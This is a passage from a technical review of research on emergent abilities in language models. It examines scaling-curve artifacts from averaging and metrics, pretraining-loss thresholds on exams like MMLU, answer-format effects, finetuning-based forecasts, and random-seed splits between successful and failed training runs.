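If the better circuit determines the result, F falls by 0.23, then 0.46, then 1.15. If both circuits must succeed, as in a two-step task, F falls by 0.93, then 0.74, then 0.54. Under the better-circuit rule, a line fitted to the first two models would reflect only circuit A and predict a pass rate of 1.8% for the largest model, when the actual rate would be 28%. Even 100,000 samples from the smallest model would not reveal circuit B.

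Hu and colleagues call their rule for combining circuits "majority voting", but their formula takes the maximum, and the proof of acceleration applies to the maximum, not to a vote. With three circuits, a majority needs at least two to be right. When success rates are low, the chance of that is roughly the product of the two best rates, as in a task with two steps. The growth of F then slows, except where a new pair of circuits becomes the best two.

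To test the idea, the researchers fitted a softened version of the two-circuit formula to the in-context tasks, and it matched the data better than a straight line. This is weak evidence because the formula has four adjustable constants, compared with the line's two, and there are at most seven models to fit. The theorem also doesn't quite cover the softened formula, which is concave around the point where the circuits swap places but slightly convex further away. The researchers didn't look inside the models for the two circuits, and they call their validation of the hypothesis "superficial".

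Some of the same researchers later tested a related idea on very small transformers in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). They trained the networks on addition modulo 113, which a network can either memorise or learn as a rule, and then mixed in a second task with random labels, which it could only memorise. The networks then had to be about 1,570 times larger before they began to generalise on addition. Giving the two tasks separate parameters reduced that size. So competition between memorising and generalising can delay an ability until a much larger scale, at least in this toy setting. The same competition is one explanation for grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training examples. But the researchers report the best of three runs at each size, which favours success, and they do not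 measure whether the pass rate follows a best-of-two curve.

### What twenty questions can do to the curve

Each in-context task has only 20 test questions. Hu and colleagues estimate the resulting error by repeatedly resampling those 20 questions. This shows how much the curve depends on the choice of questions, but not how much it would change with a second training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) suggests that the change might be large, since some small Pythia models learned a repetition task only with certain random seeds.

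For the tasks where improvement speeds up, the researchers also only fitted curves to the results. They did not use the smaller models to predict the acceleration and then check the prediction on the largest model.

A more basic problem comes from averaging. Suppose a task has one easy question and 19 hard ones. The pass rate is exp(−4N^(−0.5)) on the easy question and exp(−80N^(−0.5)) on each hard one. Every question follows the scaling law exactly, and with the same exponent. If each model is four times as large as the one before, F falls by 0.69 per step for every individual question. The average over the 20 questions behaves quite differently:

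| Model size | Average pass rate | Fall in F since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | |
| 4 | 0.7% | 0.34 |
| 16 | 1.8% | 0.22 |
| 64 | 3.0% | 0.13 |
| 256 | 4.5% | 0.12 |
| 1,024 | 12% | 0.39 |
| 4,096 | 32% | 0.61 |
| 16,384 | 56% | 0.67 |

In small models, nearly all the successes come from the easy question. As its pass rate approaches 100%, the average can't rise much above 5% until models begin to solve the hard questions. Growth therefore slows at first, which makes F convex. Once the hard questions contribute, growth speeds up again and F becomes concave. Someone who tested only the last four models would find accelerated emergence on the task, even though no individual question shows it.

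Hu and colleagues fitted HumanEval question by question because they knew averaging could distort the fit. They did not do this for the in-context tasks, reasoning that people had written these questions to test a single skill, so the difficulty might not vary. That is plausible for copying a list of letters, but they don't report checking it. Separate values of F for the 20 questions would show whether the acceleration occurs in individual questions or only in their average.

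Pass rates on a single question can rise unevenly, however. On one easy HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% at 1.5 billion parameters, but only from 35% to 36% between 0.2 and 0.5 billion. The rates published for this problem are all multiples of 1/1,600, so they probably come from 1,600 answers per model, which would make the sampling error about one percentage point. The stall is therefore more likely to reflect differences between the training runs than sampling error, and a few such irregularities could change the shape of a curve drawn through seven points.

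Unequal difficulty also matters in much larger models. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* that an average pass rate follows the simple law only if the questions have similar losses. If the losses have mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−loss) is approximately exp(−μ)·(1 + σ²/2) when the variance is small, so any change in the spread of difficulty also changes the shape of the curve. They therefore grouped questions whose pass rates had developed similarly across small models and fitted a curve to each group. The fitted curves predicted the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks with an average error of 1.55%.

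That success supports the view that ordinary scaling on questions of unequal difficulty explains much of the irregularity in benchmark scores. But Xu and colleagues extrapolated directly only for groups of questions that scaled predictably, and inferred the full benchmark score from those. The groups they left out could have included one with accelerating pass rates. They also consider PassUntil impractical because it requires too much computation, which may be one reason few researchers have measured such small pass rates in large models.

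### Larger tests of the law

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested the straight line on a much larger scale in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted −log(accuracy) as a power law in training compute. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows as the square of model size, so a line that is straight against model size on log axes is also straight against compute. For multiple-choice tasks, they first subtracted the score expected from guessing.

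When extrapolated to models that used up to 6.7 times as much compute, the straight line missed the actual scores on 12 benchmarks by an average of 2.0 percentage points, and the one-bend formula of Caballero and colleagues missed by 2.5. But the one-bend formula was more accurate on six of the benchmarks, so the results don't show that a straight line is always enough. The straight-line fits by Krajewski and colleagues also excluded every run that scored within five points of chance, because those scores were too noisy, and PassUntil was designed to measure performance in that range.

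The law may also depend on the details of the experiment. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how pretraining loss relates to task performance in existing data. They found that a linear law fitted closely in only a minority of cases, even after a suitable transformation, and that seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely change the trend. The five accelerating curves could therefore look different with another training mixture or prompt.

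The closest large counterpart to PassUntil is by Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at several stages of training, and 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. For each problem they drew at least 16,384 answers per model, some 900 million in total. They then fitted

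−log(pass rate) = E + A·C^(−α),

where C is training compute and E is a floor that more compute cannot remove. For a single attempt at a GSM8K problem, the best fit had a floor of about 2, which would keep the pass rate below roughly 14% however large the models became. When they counted a problem as solved if any of about 100 attempts succeeded, the floor disappeared.

Their formula requires E to be zero or more, so F can be straight or convex but never concave. A good fit therefore cannot rule out acceleration on some of the problems. But if the average pass rate had been accelerating, the best fit would have set E to zero, and for single attempts the fitted E was above zero. Across these models, growth in the average GSM8K pass rate slows, as expected while the easier problems still account for most of the successes.

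## Exam scores that stay at chance until pretraining loss falls far enough

Model size is only a rough guide to what a language model has learned, because a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a much larger one. For example, LLaMA-13B used less training compute than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 but beat it on the exam collection MMLU. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore plots task scores against pretraining loss. Scores on most tasks rose steadily as the loss fell, but scores on exams and mathematics problems stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the exams, this threshold remained under continuous metrics.

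### One curve for models of every size

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and a model with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion. The text was four parts English to one part Chinese. They tested a saved copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, using 12 datasets that cover six kinds of task, each in both languages: factual questions, common-sense continuations, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams, and mathematics word problems.

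For each dataset, the scores of all three models fell on the same curve when plotted against pretraining loss. Two models with the same loss had about the same score, whether they had reached that loss through more parameters or more text. On most tasks, the three models had separate curves when their scores were plotted against compute.

A model saved partway through training differs slightly from a finished one, because developers usually shrink the updates towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss further. Du and colleagues therefore also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each to the end of its own schedule, with 0.3 to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. Among these models, those with similar loss also mostly had similar scores.

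On eight of the datasets, scores improved throughout. On the other four, scores were flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU (four-option questions in 57 subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school mathematics test GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. None of the 28 smaller models clearly beat chance on them, so the evidence for a threshold comes from only three training runs.

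In published results for LLaMA and Pythia, models with similar loss also mostly had similar scores, but these results couldn't confirm the threshold. Even the largest Pythia model performs at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers didn't publish mid-training scores on these tests.

### Scoring the same exams continuously

To test whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused the kink, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the average probability the model gives to the correct option and the Brier score. Their Brier score sums the squared errors for all four options, so its values are higher than if it counted only the correct option. Accuracy and both continuous scores became better than chance at about the same pretraining loss.

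The Brier score had also been falling before the threshold, which looks like smooth progress. But a Brier score can also improve because a model becomes less overconfident, as in the earlier two-option example. With four options, a model that gives each one a probability of 0.25 scores

0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 when A is correct and 1 + 1 = 2 otherwise. Since A is correct a quarter of the time, the model's average score is 1.5. The table adds two more hypothetical models.

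| Model's behaviour | Accuracy | Average probability of the correct option | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A a probability of 1 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Always gives A 0.7 and the others 0.1 each | 25% | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| Always gives each option 0.25 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always certain, and right on 40% of questions | 40% | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The models in the top three rows all give answers that don't depend on the question, yet their Brier scores range from 1.50 to 0.75. Du and colleagues conclude that a Brier score above 0.75 is no better than guessing, and that a fall towards 0.75 isn't real improvement. This rule can be wrong, because the model in the last row has learned some of the answers but is so overconfident that its Brier score is worse than a uniform guess.

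The average probability of the correct option avoids both problems. It is 0.25 for any model that ignores the question, as long as each letter is correct equally often, and it rises for the model in the last row. It is also linear in the option probabilities, so a gradual change in them cannot appear as a kink. It is therefore the paper's best evidence that the scoring does not cause the kink on these two exams.

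Measuring only the loss on the correct answer can still give a smooth curve. Xia and colleagues did this on BIG-Bench and found steady improvement on almost every task. Du and colleagues reply that the loss on the wrong options was also falling, and that the two losses diverged only late in training. Wei and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in LaMDA.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how the wrong options affect the link between a model's score and its training compute. They calculated how closely scores followed compute on each question, using five model families and a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer.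 The share dropped to about 40% when they divided that answer's probability by the total for all the available options. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, and accuracy followed compute even less closely.

Suppose a model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If the other three options get 0.2 each, the model is right and its Brier score is 0.48. If one wrong option gets the whole 0.6, the model is wrong and its Brier score is 0.72. The probability of the correct option therefore doesn't determine accuracy or the Brier score by itself. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues also argue that such shifts between wrong options don't cancel out when averaged over questions.

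The loss on the correct answer is easy to predict, but it doesn't measure whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. The scores that do measure this are harder to predict. This helps explain why forecasts of exam scores fail, but not why three models of different sizes would begin to improve at the same pretraining loss.

### Rereading LaMDA's Brier scores

Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2023 that LaMDA's multiple-choice jumps disappear under the Brier score. Du and colleagues count four BIG-Bench tasks in those plots, with two, two, four and five options, and argue that only the largest LaMDA model gets a better Brier score on them than a uniform guess would. On this reading, the smooth curves mostly show small models becoming less badly calibrated, and the ability still appears only at the largest size.

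Du and colleagues' reading depends on an assumption about how the 2023 paper calculated the score. If the squared errors are simply added up, a uniform guess scores 0.5 with two options, 0.75 with four and 0.8 with five. Du and colleagues assume that the total was then divided by the number of options, which gives baselines of 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. They infer this from a task about Swahili and English proverbs, where the smallest model scores 0.25, which would be far better than chance without the division.

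The 2023 paper defines the score only for outcomes with two possibilities, as the squared error of the predicted probability. That matches the assumed baseline of 0.25 for the two-option tasks. For tasks with more options, the paper might have counted only the error on the correct option, which would put the baselines at 0.56 and 0.64. A model could then beat chance with a much larger error than Du and colleagues allow. Their interpretation is more plausible, because the tasks were chosen on the basis that small models perform at chance on them, but they call it a hypothesis. Even if they are right, a single model above the baseline can't show whether the improvement began with a kink.

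### From a loss threshold to a model size

Du and colleagues propose a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. If 0 stands for guessing, the score at loss L is

score(L) = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls.

This can be turned into a statement about model size. For a fixed amount of training text, a common scaling law is

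L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, and N₀ and α are positive constants. A model of size N* is exactly at the threshold if L(N*) = η. Then (N₀/N*)^α = η − L∞, and solving for N* gives

N* = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

The score stays at chance until the model is large enough for its pretraining loss to fall below the threshold, and then the score improves with size. Wei and colleagues had described this pattern, but here it follows from a smooth scaling law and a threshold in loss.

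With made-up values of L∞ = 1.8, N₀ = 100 million and α = 0.25, a threshold of 2.2 corresponds to 3.9 billion parameters and a threshold of 2.1 to 12.3 billion. A small error in the threshold therefore causes a large error in the estimated model size. If the threshold were below 1.8, no model trained on that amount of text would reach it, and developers would need more text as well as more parameters.

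The definition allows the score to jump at the threshold, because f could start well above zero, but the measured curves rise gradually from chance as the loss falls. Since L(N) is smooth, a score curve with a kink but no jump against loss also has no jump against model size.

The definition also covers the eight tasks that improve "from the very beginning." An untrained model that gives equal probability to all 65,000 tokens in this vocabulary has a loss of about 11 and would perform at chance on all 12 datasets. Scores on the eight tasks must therefore have risen above chance before the first copy of the model was saved, after some 43 billion tokens. Like MMLU, these tasks have a loss above which models perform at chance. MMLU's score starts to rise later, and perhaps more abruptly.

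The shared value of 2.2 is less surprising than it would be for four unrelated tasks, since two are exams and the other two are the same mathematics problems in different languages. The mathematics results are also weaker evidence, because Du and colleagues scored them only by exact match after the model wrote out several steps of working, and so could have missed a small but growing pass rate. They also found tipping points on three BIG-Bench tasks, but they didn't rescore these with continuous metrics either.

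### Knowing the answer and choosing the letter

An MMLU question normally lists four options labelled A to D, and the model answers with a letter. To score above chance, the model needs some knowledge of the subject and must also compare the options and match its choice to the right letter. If models learn to compare and match options late, the loss threshold could mark when they learn to answer multiple-choice questions, even if they already knew some of the subject.

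Hu and Frank (2024) studied this kind of problem more generally in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They borrowed the idea from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a test of some ability because the test also requires memory or an understanding of the question. They compared harder and easier ways of testing the same ability in 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one comparison, the harder test required the model to answer "1" or "2" to indicate which of two sentences was more grammatical. The easier test checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability.

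Models generally did better on the easier version, and the gap tended to be wider for smaller models. This interaction with size was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested. In the Pythia models, however, the gap hardly changed with size. A 7-billion-parameter model also showed its abilities earlier in training on the easier tests. On the grammar test that required a number as the answer, Pythia and OLMo models were close to chance at every size, although they did better when the researchers compared sentence probabilities. The numbered format closely resembles MMLU's lettered answers, but Hu and Frank did not test MMLU.

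For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens, changing only the random seed. On standard MMLU, the models averaged 25.9%, and the average probability of the correct letter was 0.251. The same models averaged 37.5% in a cloze format, which leaves out the list of options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. Their cloze scores rose steadily during training, while their standard scores showed almost no trend.

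They also trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. After around 800 billion tokens, its standard MMLU score jumped, both in accuracy and in the probability of the correct answer, and overtook its cloze score. Fully trained large models also score higher in the standard format. Llama 3 70B, for example, scores 78.7% when answering with letters and 60.6% in cloze format.

This is strong evidence that the MMLU threshold is at least partly about the format. A continuous metric can't measure what a model knows if the model can't yet use the answer letters, because their probabilities then contain no information about that knowledge. The cloze score may overstate the knowledge, since a correct answer can be the most natural-sounding text. But a single skill needed for every question seems much more likely to arrive all at once than knowledge of 57 subjects. In *Compression Represents Intelligence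 Linearly* (2024), MMLU scores likewise follow how well models compress text, another way of expressing their loss, much more closely in cloze format than in the standard one.

Two of Du and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. RACE, a reading-comprehension test, also uses multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples, but its scores improved from the start. Du and colleagues think MMLU is simply harder, because RACE supplies the text that contains the answer. They describe the two prompting formats as similar but don't specify whether the model answered RACE with letters. If it did, learning to use letters can't be the whole explanation. GSM8K has no answer options, so something else must explain its threshold, such as exact-match scoring.

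Learning a format also doesn't make all of a model's knowledge available in it. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 facts through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, asking for each fact in six formats. In 48% of cases where the model could already retrieve a fact in one format and was competent in another, it still couldn't retrieve the fact in the second format at the expected point. This fits the shape of the MMLU curve. A model's score rises above chance once it can use the letters, but it may then have to learn many facts separately in that format.

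### Moving the threshold with finetuning

If small models already have some of the knowledge, a little training on the task should bring it out. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tested this with saved copies of OpenLLaMA models that had 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They described the curve with

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

which is flat at B until the loss L falls to E and then rises in a straight line. When they finetuned the models, meaning that they trained them further on examples of the task, E moved to a higher loss. Weaker models could now beat chance on MMLU and GSM8K. At a given pretraining loss, the shift was about the same for all three model sizes. When the researchers varied the number of examples for the 3-billion-parameter models, more examples moved the threshold further.

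The shift follows a regular pattern, so it can be used for forecasting. Snell and colleagues fitted the threshold after finetuning on D examples as

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C.

They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the threshold without finetuning. Using only 3-billion-parameter models, nearly all of them at chance, they predicted the threshold to within 0.1 on MMLU, GSM8K and two other tasks. When they left out the more advanced copies, they found that they could have predicted it with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two tasks.

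These results weaken the claim by Du and colleagues that one cannot predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from models with higher loss. Extrapolating from flat scores does fail, but finetuning makes weak models' scores improve as loss falls, and that trend can be extrapolated. The forecasts are still short-range, and an error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate forecast for a difficult programming test, Snell and colleagues put the threshold 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which corresponds to about 325 billion parameters on that model family's scaling curve.

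They also found that the jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, remained when they scored the models by probability. That independently supports the result by Du and colleagues on MMLU. But their experiments don't settle whether finetuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that was already there. They often needed only a few hundred examples to move the threshold, and so few are more likely to teach the format of a 57-subject exam than its content.

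Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, reach the stronger conclusion that most reported cases of emergence disappear when all models are finetuned on the same task data, including cases that the choice of metric couldn't explain. The finetuning is meant to even out differences in practice, since developers increasingly include material resembling the benchmarks in their training data and some models have had much more of it than others. After finetuning, MMLU accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale. This is compatible with the results of Snell and colleagues, since a threshold that moves far enough will fall below the smallest model tested.

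### How far the loss determines the score

The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used. A model trained on repetitive text will have a lower loss than one trained on varied text, even if it has learned less. A different tokenizer also changes how much there is to predict in each token. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the loss of different models on a shared set of text.

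Measuring the models' loss on the same text doesn't produce a universal threshold either. Snell and colleagues compared two series of OpenLLaMA models that differed only in their training data, measuring loss on C4, a public collection of web text. The second series began to improve on MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher loss than the first. The choice of shared text matters too. Lourie and colleagues compared the scores of models trained on either C4 or another collection, RedPajama, on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test. Which collection seemed to give better results at a given loss depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code.

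Lourie and colleagues also found that the shape of a curve can depend on the range of losses. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models but a clearer one in another group whose losses covered a wider range. MMLU scores rose in both groups, but the curves had quite different shapes. In their review, 28 of 46 tasks did not scale predictably. Scores on some of these tasks improved suddenly, while others got worse, changed direction, varied too much or had no trend, so a threshold is one of several ways a task can depart from a smooth curve.

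When the training text stays the same, the loss is a much better guide to ability. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that the relation between the two then holds across model sizes, architectures and even tokenizers. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that models trained with different ways of stretching limited data fall on a single curve relating loss to task performance. For tasks on which its models were near chance, including GSM8K, it measured performance by the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy. For the others, it used average accuracy over five tasks. Such averages are useful because scores on single tasks vary considerably from one checkpoint to the next, especially in small models, as *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) explains. Neither the loss on correct answers nor an average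 over tasks can show whether accuracy on a particular exam has a threshold.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models with similar pretraining loss sometimes performed differently on reasoning tasks after finetuning, and that a model with lower loss sometimes did worse. Du and colleagues tested their models without finetuning, so this limits their result without contradicting it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* challenges their result more directly. It reports that MMLU results can split into separate clusters when only the random seed changes, even under a continuous metric, and Du and colleagues trained each of their three large models only once.

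## Runs of the same model that split into successes and failures

Most of the scaling curves discussed so far use one training run per model size, so some of their jumps may come from lucky and unlucky random seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues tested this idea by training small models hundreds of times. On several tasks the runs formed two clusters, one of successes and one of failures, and the clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

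### How one run per size turns a slope into a step

Suppose a successful run scores 90% on a test and a failed run scores 5%, whatever the model's size, and the chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.8 as the models grow.

| Relative model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 39% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 56% | 90% |
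| 8 | 0.8 | 73% | 90% |

The average score rises by 17 points at every step, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90% between the second size and the third. Someone who trains one model of each size never sees the average. There is a 54% chance that their smaller models all fail and their larger ones all succeed, which looks like a clear case of emergence. The jump falls between the second size and the third in fewer than half of those cases. There is also a 39% chance that the score drops at some point as the models get larger.

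If a share q of the runs succeed, the average score is

average = q·s + (1 − q)·f,

where s is the average score of the successful runs and f that of the failed ones. The average can rise because more runs succeed or because the successful runs get better, and one run per size can't separate the two.

### Adding longer numbers than the model has seen

In the most thorough experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote each answer starting with the last digit, and the numbers came with hints that marked which digits belonged together. Earlier work had shown that transformers can handle longer sums than they trained on with this help.

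A transformer is a stack of layers, each with one or more attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. One series of networks had six layers and one to 12 heads per layer. The other had one to 12 layers and eight heads per layer. The researchers trained 200 networks of each size with different random seeds, until they converged on sums of the lengths seen in training.

None of the smallest networks could add the longer numbers. A cluster of highly successful runs suddenly appeared at three layers in one series and at two heads in the other, though most runs still failed. The researchers call this point the minimum capacity for the task. Success became the most common outcome only in larger networks. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy grew gradually with size, as did the average accuracy of those runs, except for the step from two layers to three.

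The minimum capacity can therefore be well below the size at which an ordinary scaling curve jumps. A researcher who did one run per size would probably see only failures just above that minimum and conclude that those networks were too small to learn the task.

It is less certain how abrupt the minimum capacity is. Layers can only be added whole, and going from one head to two doubles the network's width, so the experiment can't show what happens in between. Even 200 failures in 200 runs show only that the chance of success is probably below about 1.5%. An appendix also lists the two-layer networks among the most clearly bimodal, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold at three layers.

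A counting task gives better evidence of a hard limit. The network receives two numbers and must write out the sequence from one to the other. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers and is then tested on sequences of 60. Single-layer networks of every width tested counted almost perfectly at the training lengths but failed at the longer one in every run.

On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then recovered as the four-layer networks got wider. But among runs with over 50% accuracy, the average kept improving, so the decline came from fewer runs succeeding. A score can therefore fall with size even when the models that learn the skill don't get worse at it.

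### Clusters in the loss

Scoring by exact match can make one broad cluster of runs look like two. Suppose that the loss per digit varies between runs from 0.0001 to 1, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that all 40 digits of an answer have to be right. Then 31% of the runs would score below 10%, 36% would score above 90%, and only a third would fall in between. The distribution of the loss would still have a single peak near zero and a long tail.

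Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored each run by the largest loss on any token of the correct answer, averaged over the test sums. They chose the largest loss because mistakes are rare, and an average over all tokens would hide them. The addition runs still formed two clusters under this score and under the lowest probability given to any correct token. On the counting task, the losses of the failed runs formed a broad bump instead of a compact cluster.

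Under this score, a wide gap between clusters means that the loss differs widely on at least some tokens. But the score depends only on the worst token. One run might give every digit of a 40-digit answer a probability of 0.99, while another does the same for 39 digits but gives the last one 0.01. Their error scores would be 0.01 and 4.6, but their average losses per digit would be 0.01 and 0.12. The clusters therefore show that runs differ sharply on the digits with the highest loss, which could be a small part of the answer.

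### Relearning to answer MMLU

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would be very expensive, so the researchers started from copies of two finished models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In each copy, they gave new random weights to the last attention layer and to the output head, which converts the network's internal state into token probabilities. They then trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and practice questions for MMLU.

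With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the 80 copies of the smaller model scored close to zero. With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. With more than 20%, every copy scored around 25% or higher.

Guessing would score 25%, so a model that scores near zero isn't answering with a valid letter. The split therefore mostly separates copies that had relearned the answer format from those that had not. This same skill may explain part of MMLU's loss threshold. Copies in the upper cluster could still be guessing, so the experiment is good evidence that runs can split over a simple skill but provides little evidence about knowledge of the 57 subjects.

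All 80 copies of the larger model scored around 25% or higher with 10% MMLU data. That fits the idea that success becomes more reliable with size, but the comparison doesn't isolate size, because the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice. With less MMLU data, copies of the larger model also split into successes and failures, though the researchers trained only 20 copies per mixture.

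To check that the clusters in the loss were more than chance bumps in a histogram, they used the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985) introduced in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. The test uses a curve showing the share of runs whose loss is at or below each value. If the runs form one cluster, the curve gets steeper up to the cluster's peak and flatter after it. If they form two, the curve is steep, then nearly flat across the gap, then steep again. The test finds the one-cluster curve that best fits the measured one, and the dip is the largest vertical distance between them.

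When runs form two very tight clusters, the dip is half the smaller cluster's share of the runs. It is 0.25 if the runs split evenly and 0.05 if only a tenth of them fail, so a rare failure is harder to detect than an even split. To judge whether a dip is too large to be due to chance, one compares it with dips in random samples from a uniform distribution. In large samples, this is the single-peaked distribution most likely to produce a large dip by chance.

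For the smaller Qwen model with 10% MMLU data, the test on the loss gave a p-value below 0.001, which is strong evidence against a single cluster. The test doesn't show how many clusters there are, and there may be more than two. In the runs with 5% MMLU data, accuracy was almost always near zero, but the runs still formed separate groups when measured by the loss, a continuous metric.

Across the 80 seeds, the general training loss formed a single smooth, nearly symmetrical cluster, so the split on MMLU was not just a sign that some runs had gone badly overall. A developer who watched only the training loss would have missed the split.

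### Two rules that fit the same training sentences

A failed run in the addition experiment cannot add longer numbers, but in a task called question formation, the two clusters correspond to two different rules. The model has to turn a statement into a question by moving a verb such as "can" or "will" to the front. For "The dog who can swim will bark", English grammar requires moving the verb of the main clause, which gives "Will the dog who can swim bark?" A shortcut based on word order moves the first such verb instead, which gives "Can the dog who swim will bark?" Both rules give the same answer on the training questions, so the training data don't determine which rule the model should learn. The test uses only sentences on which the rules disagree, so a model scores 100% if it follows the grammatical rule and 0% if it follows the shortcut.

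Researchers noticed the seed's influence on this task well before the debate about emergence. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained one type of recurrent network many times and measured how often it chose the correct first word on such sentences. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 90% across networks that differed only in their seed. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, later found that performance on the test sentences stabilized during training only when a model committed to one of the two rules.

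The model only had to copy the other training sentences. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of these that had a clause embedded in the middle, and trained 80 transformers at each setting. Sentences with an embedded clause favour the grammatical rule. When their share reached 10%, average test accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%. Most runs at this setting scored between 80% and 100%, and the rest scored 0%. Even when all the copied sentences had embedded clauses, some runs learned the shortcut.

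With the share fixed at 90%, the scores of three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%, which suggests that these networks applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Greater size made the networks more systematic, even when they were wrong. The dip test again confirmed a split in the loss.

### What the splits concede to each side

On this evidence, people who regard emergent abilities as real are right that one model can have a skill that an otherwise identical model lacks, and that the difference can show in the loss. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo assumed that the loss on a task improves smoothly with model size. Near a split, the average loss over many runs can improve smoothly even if the loss in the single runs that researchers plot does not.

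The sceptics are right that a jump in a published curve may not mark anything special about the model size where it appears. If the chance that a run succeeds rises gradually with model size, the size at which the curve jumps depends partly on luck. A forecast would then need trends for both the share of runs that succeed and how well those runs perform.

The probabilities in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* change mostly gradually, but even the results across all seeds change suddenly in two cases. Successful addition runs appear at the minimum capacity, and average accuracy on question formation jumps. The paper itself calls the discontinuities real, so a plain-language summary of it goes too far in saying that the switch "isn't really sudden at all".

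It is also unclear how many of the well-known jumps come from luck with seeds. In the imaginary example at the start of this section, the score drops somewhere in 39% of cases, so a large collection of single-run curves should contain many that fall and rise again. Some BIG-Bench tasks do have such curves, and Zhao and colleagues suggest bimodality as the cause. But luck alone doesn't explain why Du and colleagues' three models, each a different size, all rose above chance on exams at about the same pretraining loss. If each run had an independent chance of learning to answer, their thresholds would probably be more scattered.

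### Repeated pretraining runs

The experiments on addition and question formation used very small networks, and the MMLU experiment retrained models that had already learned the exam once. Full pretraining with many seeds is a more direct test. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public collection of such runs. It covers Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size, including the original runs.

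Average scores on multiple-choice benchmarks were very similar across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs. Both were of models with 410 million parameters, and both also had spikes in their training loss. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes similar failures. Of eight runs of one model, five ended with a loss between 2.94 and 2.98 on general text, and the other three ended at 3.07, 3.19 and 3.68. These failures affected the models' overall performance, unlike failures where a model misses one skill while its general loss looks normal.

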